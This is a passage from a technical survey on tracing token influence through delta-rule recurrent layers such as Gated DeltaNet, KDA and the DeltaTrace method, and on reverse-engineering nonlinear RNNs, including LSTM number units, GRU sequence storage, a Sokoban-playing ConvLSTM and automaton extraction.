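Counting in a cycle, such as tracking the hour on a clock, requires a rotation. Neither a reflection nor any Gated DeltaNet transition can provide one, because these matrices are symmetric and have only real eigenvalues. Two reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors. DeltaProduct produces a rotation by making two corrections per token. Siems and colleagues produce one in a single KDA step by letting the decays range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. For example, the decay Diag(−1, 1) is a reflection, and combining it with a correction along k = (1, 1)/√2 gives a quarter turn. With its usual nonnegative decays, KDA also has only real eigenvalues.

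The table gives the number of layers that suffice according to known proofs, with β up to 2 in every case and any possible change allowed as an input:

| Task | Gated DeltaNet | DeltaProduct, two corrections | Complex KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counting in a cycle of three or more | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rearrangements of three objects | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rearrangements of four objects | 4 | 1 | 1 |
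| Rearrangements of five or more objects | 4 | 3 | 3 |

At fixed precision, one layer of Gated DeltaNet provably can't do any of these tasks except parity. For five objects, Siems and colleagues also rule out one layer of Complex KDA if each head visits only finitely many states.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training finds them. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 changes and tested them on longer ones. On rearrangements of three and four objects, only the version with both extended ranges kept working on longer sequences, though its accuracy still declined for four objects. With only one of the two extensions, the score for three objects was about 0.2 on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1), the same as for a model that tracks only whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. In one successful head, β settled near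 2 and the decays near 1 and −1, as the theory predicts. On a harder set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, which one layer can represent, ordinary training failed. A smaller model succeeded when it started close to a solution worked out by hand.

Even a correct solution is fragile, because a linear recurrence doesn't repair small errors. If training leaves β at 1.99 instead of 2, each flip multiplies the stored value by −0.99, and after 1,000 flips only 0.00004 of it remains. A nonlinear network with stable fixed points pulls its state back after small disturbances. This may be why, in the parity tests of Hartl and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet with negative multipliers did much worse on long strings while a model with sLSTM layers did not. Siems and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained single-layer models to continue a repeating sound. Beyond the training length, Complex KDA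 did far better than a transformer, but a GRU had the lowest error.

Language models gain less from rotations. At 1.3 billion parameters, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on the question-answering tests, and the matching KDA model averaged 54.09%. Training did produce the negative decays and values of β above 1 that Complex KDA newly allows, as well as transitions with complex eigenvalues, mainly in the first two layers. The role of these transitions is unknown.

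### Current models

Delta-rule layers now appear in large language models, usually alongside a smaller number of full attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers with one full attention layer, so the largest of the three versions examined has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers out of 60. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 use KDA. *DASC* (2026), a paper on compressing such models' memories, counts 20 KDA layers with 32 heads each in Kimi Linear and 69 with 96 heads each in Kimi K3. Siems and colleagues also list recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI that use KDA.

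The two families differ in practice as their equations suggest. *DASC* calculates from the weights how long each part of the memory lasts. In Qwen3-Next this time is the same throughout each head, whereas in the Kimi models it varies between the coordinates of a single head. Every token in Kimi K3 has a separate source weight in each of 6,624 KDA heads, and an analyst cannot simply divide out the decay in any of them.

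### Memories that are themselves neural networks

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Skₜ − vₜ‖². The gradient with respect to S is (Skₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ, and subtracting βₜ times this gradient gives the DeltaNet update. The memory S is therefore a small linear model that the layer trains on each new key-value pair.

Test-Time Training (TTT) and Titans, both from 2024, extend this idea to larger memories. In TTT-MLP, the state consists of the weights of a small MLP, which the layer updates by gradient descent on the text it is reading. Yang and colleagues describe Titans as adding momentum and a decay of the weights to TTT. For a memory f(k) = W₂φ(W₁k), where φ is a nonlinear function, the error is e = f(k) − v and one step gives

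W₂ ← W₂ − β e φ(W₁k)ᵀ

W₁ ← W₁ − β (W₂ᵀe ⊙ φ′(W₁k)) kᵀ.

The old weights now appear inside φ and its derivative φ′, and they also multiply each other, so the update is nonlinear in the state even when the keys, values and write strengths are fixed. It would still be nonlinear without φ, because W₂ and W₁ would still be multiplied together.

The smallest example is an MLP memory with two weights a and b that returns ab for a key of 1 and has no φ. With a = b = 1 at the start and a step size of 0.1, writing the value 2 instead of 1 at the first step raises the final output by 0.160 if the second value is 1, and by 0.242 if the second value is 3. In a one-number delta-rule memory with the same settings, the same change raises the output by 0.09 in both cases. The stored values in an MLP memory therefore affect each other's contributions, whereas a delta-rule source weight never depends on what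 other tokens store.

TTT limits how often this happens. Yang and colleagues describe it as linear within a chunk of tokens and nonlinear from one chunk to the next. The layer computes all the gradients in a chunk from the same starting weights, so the weight updates add up. With chunks of 16 tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens has 128 nonlinear steps instead of 2,048.

A delta-rule layer also becomes nonlinear in its state if it computes its keys and values from its own previous output, as the 2021 Recurrent Delta Net does. Yang and colleagues note that such extensions did better than the plain version but can't run in parallel across a sequence.

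An MLP memory needs the same methods as an LSTM, such as linearizing the updates along a single run, but its state is much larger. An MLP with 64 inputs, 256 hidden units and 64 outputs has 32,768 weights, so the Jacobian of one update would have about a billion entries.

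## How can a token's influence be traced through a delta-rule layer?

Once we fix its keys, write strengths and decays, a delta-rule layer gives every earlier token one source weight at each later position. The most direct way to trace influence is to compute the matrix of these weights, with one row for each output position and one column for each source token. Wolf and colleagues made such attention maps for other recurrent layers, including RetNet and HGRN, but not for any delta-rule layer.

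### Attention maps

The parts of a layer that surround the recurrence can be included by writing each as a matrix. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, becomes a matrix with a narrow band of nonzero entries. The activation function SiLU(x) = σ(x)·x becomes a diagonal matrix of recorded multipliers σ(x). Gates and normalization also become diagonal matrices.

A typical DeltaNet layer has the same kind of surroundings. According to *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026), its keys, queries and values each pass through a short convolution and a SiLU, and the layer normalizes its outputs. Gated DeltaNet adds an output gate. Following the same recipe, the full map for one value coordinate would be

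H = G N A Z M,

where M is the convolution, Z holds the SiLU multipliers, A is the matrix of source weights, N rescales the output and G is the output gate. The algebra is straightforward, but nobody appears to have published this full version.

The convolution and gate around the recurrence probably matter when tracing a token's influence. Wolf and colleagues used their maps of a Mamba image model to outline the main object in photographs. The full map classified 79.6% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.0% without the convolution and 75.1% without the gate.

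In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) extend the attention map to Gated DeltaNet, but only to the recurrence, A. They measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token's value. This measure equals the attention weight in softmax attention and the absolute value of the source weight in Gated DeltaNet, where they also rescale each row to sum to 1. In the three-token example from the previous section, the source weights 0.4608, −0.168 and 0.8 become 0.32, 0.12 and 0.56.

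The rescaled map drops the negative sign of token 2. The delta-rule layer that computes parity encodes its answer in the sign of the first token's weight, so the map would lose that answer. After twenty 1s, the first token would also get only 1/41 of the map, despite being the only token with a nonzero value. The 1s would get the rest because their write strengths are high.

Liu and colleagues used the maps to compare kinds of layer rather than to explain predictions, so the sign matters less. In small hybrid models they trained, the Gated DeltaNet layers concentrated their weight on relatively fewer tokens as the text grew, and rarely on the passage the model needed. Full attention layers without position encoding spread their weight more widely but put weight on that passage more often.

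Even a signed map misses some effects. Suppose one token stores the value 1 under a key, and a later token writes 0 under the same key at full strength. A query for that key now returns 0 instead of 1. In the map, the first token has a weight of 0 and the second has a weight of 1 on a value of 0, so both contributions are 0. The map therefore doesn't show the erasure, just as fixing an LSTM's gates removed the Moneybag from the explanation.

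### Comparing two runs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces influence through the keys, queries and gates as well as the values. It runs a model twice on the same fixed response, first with the original prompt and then with all the prompt tokens to be explained replaced by the end-of-text token. The score F is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and ΔF is F with the original prompt minus F with the masked one. DeltaTrace divides ΔF among the replaced tokens. A positive share means that a token supported the response, and a negative share means that it opposed it.

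Ordinary backpropagation multiplies derivatives from the output back to the input, but derivatives are tangent slopes, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as masking a word. DeltaTrace replaces each derivative with the slope of the line through the function's points in the original and masked runs. For an activation function with input a and output h, this slope is Δh/Δa, the change in output between the runs divided by the change in input.

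In the two-step network hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), if both inputs are 1 and masking sets them to 0, these slopes are the ratios of tanh's output to its input. DeltaTrace therefore gives the first input a share of 0.408 and the second 0.535, the same shares as fixing the ratios did.

### The rules for Gated DeltaNet

Activation functions have one input, but most steps of a Gated DeltaNet update multiply two quantities that can both differ between the original and masked runs. Liang and colleagues split the update into five stages. Here, P is the memory before a token, S is the memory after it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark values from the original and masked runs.

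| Stage | Computation | Change between the runs, in one ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Retained state | T = αP | α₁ΔP + Δα P₀ |
| Readout at the key | r = Tk | ΔT k₁ + T₀Δk |
| Gated correction | u = β(v − r) | β₁(Δv − Δr) + Δβ (v₀ − r₀) |
| Write | S = T + ukᵀ | ΔT + Δu k₁ᵀ + u₀Δkᵀ |
| Query read | o = Sq | ΔS q₁ + S₀Δq |

Every row is exact. In the first, the change in the old memory is multiplied by the original decay, and the change in the decay is multiplied by the masked run's memory. The row would be equally exact with the 0s and 1s swapped. DeltaTrace carries the slopes backward through the layer's whole recurrence once with each ordering, then averages the two results for every value, key, query, decay and write strength. It then carries the slopes through the convolutions and projections to earlier layers.

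In the erasure example, suppose that masking the second token changes only its write strength, from 1 to 0. The value minus the readout is −1 in both runs, so the correction is −1 without the mask and 0 with it. This credits the second token with the full −1, which is missing from the attention map.

DeltaTrace treats softmax layers similarly. It multiplies changes in the values by the two runs' average attention weights, and changes in the attention weights by the average values. It then traces the changes in the attention weights back to the queries and keys. A token can therefore get credit for directing attention to another token, which would be impossible if the attention pattern were held fixed.

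### Why the shares add up and still depend on a convention

Under the rules, the change in each operation's output exactly equals a weighted sum of the changes in its inputs. Passing the slopes backward through an operation therefore splits one contribution into several with the same total. Averaging two exact splits also preserves the total. The backward pass starts with a slope of 1 at F, where the contribution is ΔF, and the total stays at ΔF all the way to the input. A token's share is the dot product of the slope at its embedding with the change in that embedding.

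Exactness doesn't determine the individual shares, as we saw with contextual decomposition. For example, suppose a memory holds one number, the layer multiplies it by a decay, and the query reads the result. Let the stored number, the decay and the query's overlap with the stored key all be 1 in the original run and 0 in the masked run. The layer's output rises from 0 to 1, and all three are necessary for it. Three reasonable rules divide the credit differently:

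| Rule | Stored number | Decay | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average two orderings of the whole recurrence (DeltaTrace) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average at each multiplication separately | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average over all six orders (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

DeltaTrace uses the second rule for softmax attention and output gates. Its rule for the recurrence changes the three factors one at a time, in two orderings, and the decay changes second in both. One of the other two factors is still 0 at that point, so the decay gets no credit here. Liang and colleagues do not report how much the token scores change under a different rule.

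The scores also depend on the masked run. Replacing words with an end-of-text marker produces an unusual prompt, and another replacement would give a different ΔF. DeltaTrace also masks all the tokens at once, so a token's share of ΔF isn't the effect of removing that token alone. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either may change little, but the two still divide the change in F from removing both.

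### Tests on Qwen3.5

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B and compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows the importance of source tokens back through a multi-token response. They used 13 tasks with 1,243 examples in total, including retrieving facts from long texts, following variable assignments, mathematics, and answering questions that require combining several facts.

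Two of the measures, RISE and MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring), use deletion. Both mask the prompt's tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and rescore the same response after each step. The score is scaled to be 1 with the full prompt and 0 with everything masked. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. It is low if the score falls early, which means that the method ranked the important tokens first. MAS adds a penalty at each step for the gap between the remaining score and the remaining share of positive credit, so it also tests whether the method assigned the right amounts of credit. Lower is better for both.

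DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 of the 13 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. The first four rows of this table contain every case in which it did worse:

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the values of 2 keys | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.131 |
| Retrieve the values of 4 keys | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.265 | 0.224 |
| Retrieve the values of 8 keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.589 |
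| Follow a variable for 10 steps | 0.154 | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.204 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.313 | 0.237 |
| MATH | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.484 | 0.337 |

The differences in RISE for two keys and for ten steps are tiny, but the method clearly performs poorly when a question requires many keys at once. It also performed poorly in this case on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer, so the rules for Gated DeltaNet are probably not the cause.

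The third measure is recall, which for retrieval and variable tracking is the fraction of the tokens the benchmark marks as relevant evidence that rank among the top 10% to 30% of tokens. DeltaTrace had higher recall on all ten of these tasks, for example 83.5% against 60.5% when one key had two values. With eight keys, however, both methods missed most of the evidence, with recall of 14.6% against 10.7%.

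The HotpotQA test uses a stricter version, full-support recall, which counts a question only if all of its supporting facts are among the top-ranked sentences. Those sentences together may take up at most 30% of the text. DeltaTrace succeeded on 46 of the 48 questions (95.83%) and FlashTrace on 28 (58.33%).

I find the recall results more convincing than the deletion results. The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same marker and measures the same score difference that DeltaTrace divides among tokens. The large gap on HotpotQA may also be due more to FlashTrace's weakness than to DeltaTrace's strength. When Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace got 85.4%, one older method matched it and another reached 87.5%. They did not run those two older methods on Qwen3.5.

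### What a score per token leaves out

Qwen3.5-9B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers. A token's score sums its effects through all of them. The score doesn't show which layer carried the effect, under which key a layer stored the token, or whether the token acted by supplying a value, opening a gate or erasing something. It also doesn't separate the chains of key overlaps that make up a single source weight.

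The backward pass preserves the total at every stage, so an analyst could stop at a given layer and read off how much of ΔF passes through its values, keys, queries and gates. Liang and colleagues report only the totals at the input. Even the intermediate numbers would describe only one pair of runs, whereas a circuit is a claim about which parts of a network do a job across many inputs. Testing such a claim requires changing those parts and observing the result.

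### Circuits in small DeltaNet models

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on small networks trained for associative recall. The network reads a list of key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then sees one of the keys again and must produce its value. Each list had 32 pairs, and the main networks had two layers.

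Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in the list, which ruined the prediction. They then restored the original activations at one position between the two layers to find where the network carried the missing information. In the transformer, restoring the activations at the value's position recovered the correct prediction. The first layer had attached each key to its value, and the second layer looked the value up, as an induction head does.

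The corruption lowered the largest DeltaNet's probability of the right answer from 84.8% to 1.3%. Restoring the value's position gave 0.5%, while restoring the final query's position raised it to 84.7%. The first layer had therefore done both the storing and the lookup. The researchers call this direct retrieval, and also found it in Mamba.

They examined the inside of the layer only for Mamba, whose short convolution carried information about each key forward, usually to the position of the next key. Mamba could not learn the task without this convolution. A DeltaNet may depend on its convolution for a similar reason, though this is still untested. A delta-rule layer computes the key and value for each write at the same position, so it can store "3" under "C" only if the key computed at "3" contains information about the token before it.

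### A circuit in Qwen3.5

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied a similar task in Qwen3.5-9B. Each prompt lists eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asks for the value of one key. The prompt ends partway through the answer, with "The value of mango is" and a formatting mark, so the next token should be "wood".

To locate the lookup, they cut the model off after each layer in turn. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax attention layer. They then intervened on the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it, layers 16 to 18:

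| Intervention on layers 16 to 18 | Result |
|---|---|
| Set their outputs to zero | Layer 19's attention to the right pair falls from 0.83 to 0.06 |
| Copy their output at the last token from a prompt about another key | The model gives the other key's value in 99% of cases |
| Copy only their memories, just before the last token | The same, in 99% of cases |
| Copy only their input at the last token | No effect |

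The last token is only a formatting mark, so it carries no information about mangoes. The Gated DeltaNet layers retrieve the relevant key from their memories and write it at the last position. The attention layer then uses that key as its query, finds the matching pair and copies the value. When the researchers computed layer 19's queries without these three layers but kept its original keys, the right pair got the most attention in only about half of the prompts. When they kept the original queries and computed the keys without the three layers, the right pair always got the most attention.

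Later attention layers can compensate for the loss of this circuit. When the outputs of layers 16 to 18 were set to zero, the later layers recovered the value, and the model still answered every question correctly. In the 27-billion-parameter model, several groups of Gated DeltaNet layers contribute to the task, and accuracy stayed at 100% when all of them were removed.

A DeltaTrace score could show that "mango" and "wood" mattered to the answer, but not that the recurrent layers form the query while an attention layer does the lookup. Zeng and colleagues treat the three layers as a unit and copy whole memories, and copying the output of any single layer had no effect on the answer. They do not identify the keys under which the memories hold "mango", or the source weights that bring it to the last position.

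The circuit may not need the delta rule. Zeng and colleagues put the Qwen layers into Granite 4.0, a model whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2, and connected them with fitted linear maps. Granite's accuracy was 94% with the Qwen layers and 0% when they removed its own layers without replacing them. Mamba-2 has no error-correcting write, so the two kinds of recurrence can evidently do the same job here.

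*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorts models' predictions by the retrieval mechanism that would explain them, and places Qwen3.5 4B within the range of ordinary transformers. This finding is about the model's behaviour, not its layers. There appears to be no circuit study of Kimi Linear or Olmo Hybrid, another model that mixes linear and full attention.

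## Which nonlinear recurrent networks have been reverse engineered anyway?

The sentiment networks have a readable path expansion because their states stay near a line of fixed points. Most nonlinear recurrent networks lack such a convenient structure, but researchers have still explained parts of several, mostly by changing a network's internal values while it runs and observing how its output changes.

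### Two units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the LSTM language model that Jumelet and colleagues later decomposed. They gave it sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy" and counted how often it assigned the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. They then repeated the test with each of the model's 1,300 units set to zero in turn.

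Two units in the second layer stood out. In this table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10 percentage points:

| Subject | Words before the verb | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | "near the cars" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| Plural | "near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Singular | "openly and deliberately" | 98.7% | Little change | 82% |
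| Plural | "openly and deliberately" | 99.3% | 79.2% | Little change |

Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Each has a single number as its cell state, so the update cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ is easy to follow. At the subject, the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate lets in the new. The forget gate then stays near 1 until the verb, while the input gate closes after a slight delay and stays near 0. In the gate-fixed sum for such a unit, the subject has a source weight near 1 and the words after it have weights near 0. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the most influential route enters the second layer's candidate and stays in its cell until the verb.

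To find out what controls these gates, Lakretz and colleagues predicted the number of open grammatical phrases at each word from the hidden state. A small set of units had large weights in this prediction, including unit 1150, which stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply, even when other nouns and verbs intervene. Its weights into the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights into their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. An active unit 1150 thus pushes the number units toward keeping their stored values and blocking input from new nouns.

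The weights can be read this way despite the sigmoid because the sigmoid is an increasing function. A positive weight from an active unit always opens the gate further, though how much further depends on the rest of the state.

The two long-range number units are only part of the mechanism. When the verb comes soon after the subject, no single unit is essential. Ten other units in the second layer carry the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject, and removing all ten impaired agreement in the easy sentences. The researchers found that the two long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-range units but did not study it, and they did not explain how the LSTM computes unit 1150's activity from the words.

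Jumelet and colleagues concluded that this model defaults to singular verbs. The results of removing unit 988 only partly fit that conclusion. Removing the unit hardly affects accuracy when a singular subject stands next to its verb, as one would expect if singular were the default. But when "near the cars" comes between them, accuracy falls almost to chance, so the default alone can't outweigh the plural noun.

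### Sequences stored by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found GRUs that store a whole sequence in the same coordinates, whereas a number unit stores one fact in one coordinate. Their networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and then had to repeat the tokens in order, so the hidden state at the marker had to contain all the tokens and their order.

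The researchers first assumed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state reserved for it. They trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. To test it, they took the coordinates for some positions from a run on another sequence, inserted them, and checked whether the GRU repeated the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. A second version assigned subspaces to pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each intervention worked, averaged over five trained networks per size:

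| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences the GRU repeats correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Neither kind of subspace explained the smallest GRUs. Their update gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, which suggested the hypothesis in the last row, that the GRU adds nearly the same vector for a token at every position but scales it differently at each one.

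Suppose token a is the vector (1, 0), token b is (0, 1), and the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, a, b gives the state (0.1, 1.01). The b coordinate is largest, so the network outputs b. It then receives b as its next input and subtracts it, leaving (0.1, 0.01). Now a is largest, and subtracting 0.1 of it leaves (0, 0.01), so the network outputs b again. The state stores three tokens in two coordinates. The first and third tokens lie along the same coordinate, so no direction belongs to the first position. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, since the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

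To test the hypothesis, they fitted a vector e for each token and a scale sⱼ for each position j, with the GRU's weights left unchanged. Replacing token a by token b at position j then means adding a scaled difference to the state:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_b − e_a).

In the 64-unit GRU, this produced the intended sequence in 87% of cases. Accuracy fell to 21% when the parameters that determine how the scale changes with position were held fixed. Linear and MLP probes could not read all the tokens from the state at once, but probes that decoded one token at a time and used it to find the next succeeded.

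The state at the marker is thus close to a sum with one term per token, as in a diagonal linear recurrence, although the GRU's equations are nonlinear. An analyst who held the gates fixed could have found the decaying scales but not how the network uses them, because the network has to identify and remove the largest term before it can read the next. Csordás and colleagues found the sum by fitting vectors to the network's behaviour. Their intervention tests what the state contains but doesn't show which weights produce the decay or perform the subtraction.

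The gates of the 1,024-unit GRU close sharply, one group of coordinates after another, so each position does have its own subspace. Yet the intervention with scales also works on this network, in 94% of cases. The researchers attribute this to the gates still closing in order, which a suitable set of scales can imitate. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a description predicts the effect of certain changes, but weaker evidence that no other description would.

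### A network that plans its moves

The most detailed account is of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses convolutions in place of matrices, and each convolution applies the same small grid of weights at every square. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for each square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move.

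*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the network's hidden state contains a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them. The plan improves over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. The paper also shows that training rewards this behavior.

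*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network represents and builds its plan. It classifies 59 of the 96 hidden-state channels as path channels, most of them tied to one direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

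When the researchers erased the previous values of the path channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited channels to make the network choose a different move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for linear probes trained to find the same information.

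Ablations show that the network carries most of its plan from step to step through the hidden state and the nonlinear functions, and less through the additive cell state, which is the part of an LSTM that unrolls most easily. Replacing the old cell state by its average at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by only 3%. Doing it to the hidden state or to any other gate left the network unable to solve any level.

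### Reading the planner's weights

Taufeeque and colleagues could nevertheless read much of the planning algorithm from the weights. Part of their account is an ordinary path expansion. The layers that process the picture of the board have no nonlinear functions, so their kernels combine with those of the output gate into 9 by 9 kernels from pixels to gate. These kernels start short pieces of plan next to boxes, targets and the player.

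Kernels in the recurrence then extend the pieces. A kernel from a "right" channel to itself passes activation one square to the right, so a plan grows forward from a box. Another passes it one square to the left, so a plan grows backward from a target. The kernels that connect different directions produce turns, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path until the failed piece disappears.

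If plans for two directions conflict at a square, the short-term channels for each direction suppress the others, and only the stronger plan stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels.

This description makes predictions that the researchers could test:

- Plans grow one square at a time, so the network should choose whichever route connects first, not the shorter one. The researchers started a level with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.
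- If negative values cause backtracking, making them positive should stop it. In the long-term channels, this kept the neighbouring part of the plan active in 85.1% of cases. In the short-term channels it did so in only 48.9%, perhaps because negative values there also serve in the competition between directions.
- On boards larger than those in training, plans faded before they reached their target. Multiplying the kernels that update the state by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, where it had failed above 15 by 15. A factor of 1.4 made the plan in one 40 by 40 level unstable, and it got stuck in a loop.

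The last test is unusually strong evidence because changing weights the researchers had already interpreted improved performance on levels unlike those in training. Four networks trained from other random starting points also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

The account is still partial. Twenty-one channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say when the network switches from one box to another, as it sometimes does to save steps, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

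### Random switching without separate fixed points

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied networks that have to change state at random rather than keep a plan or a grammatical number. They trained ReLU networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces outputs whose probabilities depend on the current state. They analysed networks with 150 units that received 100 noise values per step.

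With the noise switched off, every network settled at a single fixed point, rather than having a stable one for each hidden state, as it might have if the states were stored like the eight memories in the three-bit task of Sussillo and Barak. Linearizing around that point explains little, because the network normally operates away from it. With noise, the state moved around a closed loop, lingering in slow regions that each favoured one output and crossing quickly from one to the next.

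To map the loop, Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each place and measured how long the preferred output took to change. The change took more than eight steps in the slow regions. Each slow region led into a zone where the change took between two and eight steps and a few directions were unstable. Beyond that zone, the crossing took less than two steps and was almost the same regardless of the noise.

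The crossings follow from the weights. In the network for two hidden states, six units, called kick neurons, are far below the ReLU's threshold in the slow regions and near it in the unstable zone. Two larger groups, of about 70 neurons in total, accumulate the noise. Each group excites itself, suppresses the other, and drives one set of three kick neurons. When enough noise has accumulated to push those three above the threshold, the state jumps. A network of 150 ReLUs has about 10⁴⁵ possible activation patterns, but to understand when it jumps, an analyst mostly needs to know the state of these six units.

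Interventions confirmed this. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reaches the group driving them, trapped the state in its current region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity or that noise made the state overshoot the next region. The same interventions on other neurons did not disrupt the switching between regions.

The researchers also used Lim's response theory. The noise averages to zero, so its first-order effect does too. The average push that keeps the state moving around the loop has to come from second-order terms, which grow with the variance of the noise. A ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, so the researchers estimated these terms from 100 noisy runs. The terms for the kick neurons were among the largest. A path expansion with one term per input would therefore miss the average push.

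The target processes had at most five hidden states, three possible outputs and symmetric transitions. When any of three states could follow any other, the network built three copies of the same loop. Torre and colleagues leave less regular processes to future work.

### Replacing the network with a list of states

The accounts so far describe what particular units or weights do. Another approach describes only the states that the network passes through, by extracting a finite automaton from it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Barez and colleagues trace this approach to work by Giles and others in the 1990s, and compare it to today's search for circuits in language models.

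The network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs limited to 3, −3 and 0, is a simple case. The old state lies between −1 and 1, so an input of 3 always makes the new state positive, an input of −3 always makes it negative, and an input of 0 keeps the sign. An automaton with a starting state, a "positive" state and a "negative" state therefore predicts the sign exactly for every sequence. The last nonzero input sets the sign and determines the automaton's state, but it had almost no weight in the tangent along a run.

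For a larger network, nobody can read the table off the equation. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from queries. L* runs the trained network on chosen strings, records which ones it accepts, and builds an automaton that fits the results. The method then compares this automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states into regions. Where the two disagree, either the automaton is wrong and L* revises it, or the division is too coarse and the method refines it.

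How much an automaton can capture depends on the architecture. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) reviews proofs about networks with finite precision that do a fixed amount of work per token. In the limit where the weights grow without bound, GRUs and simple recurrent networks can recognize exactly the sets of strings that a finite automaton can. LSTMs can do more because they can count. With the forget and input gates at 1 and a candidate of 1 for "(" and −1 for ")", the cell state is the number of open brackets, and no finite set of states covers every possible count. The counter's gate-fixed sum is also easy to read, since each bracket contributes its own 1 or −1.

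The limit is an idealization because it drives gates fully open or fully shut. Ackerman and Cybenko note that trained networks sometimes learn solutions that need gate values in between, although small amounts of noise during training break these solutions. The onion representation is one such solution because it depends on gates that close gradually.

A network can have an equivalent finite automaton that is too large to read. For example, a network that repeats up to nine tokens from a set of 30 has to distinguish about 20 trillion sequences at the marker, so its automaton needs at least that many states, whereas the fitted description of the 64-unit GRU has 2,176 numbers. For parity, no sum over tokens or products of a few tokens worked, but an automaton needs only two states.

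### Small networks and clean tasks

The explanations replace the sum over paths with different things, and they go down to the weights to different degrees:

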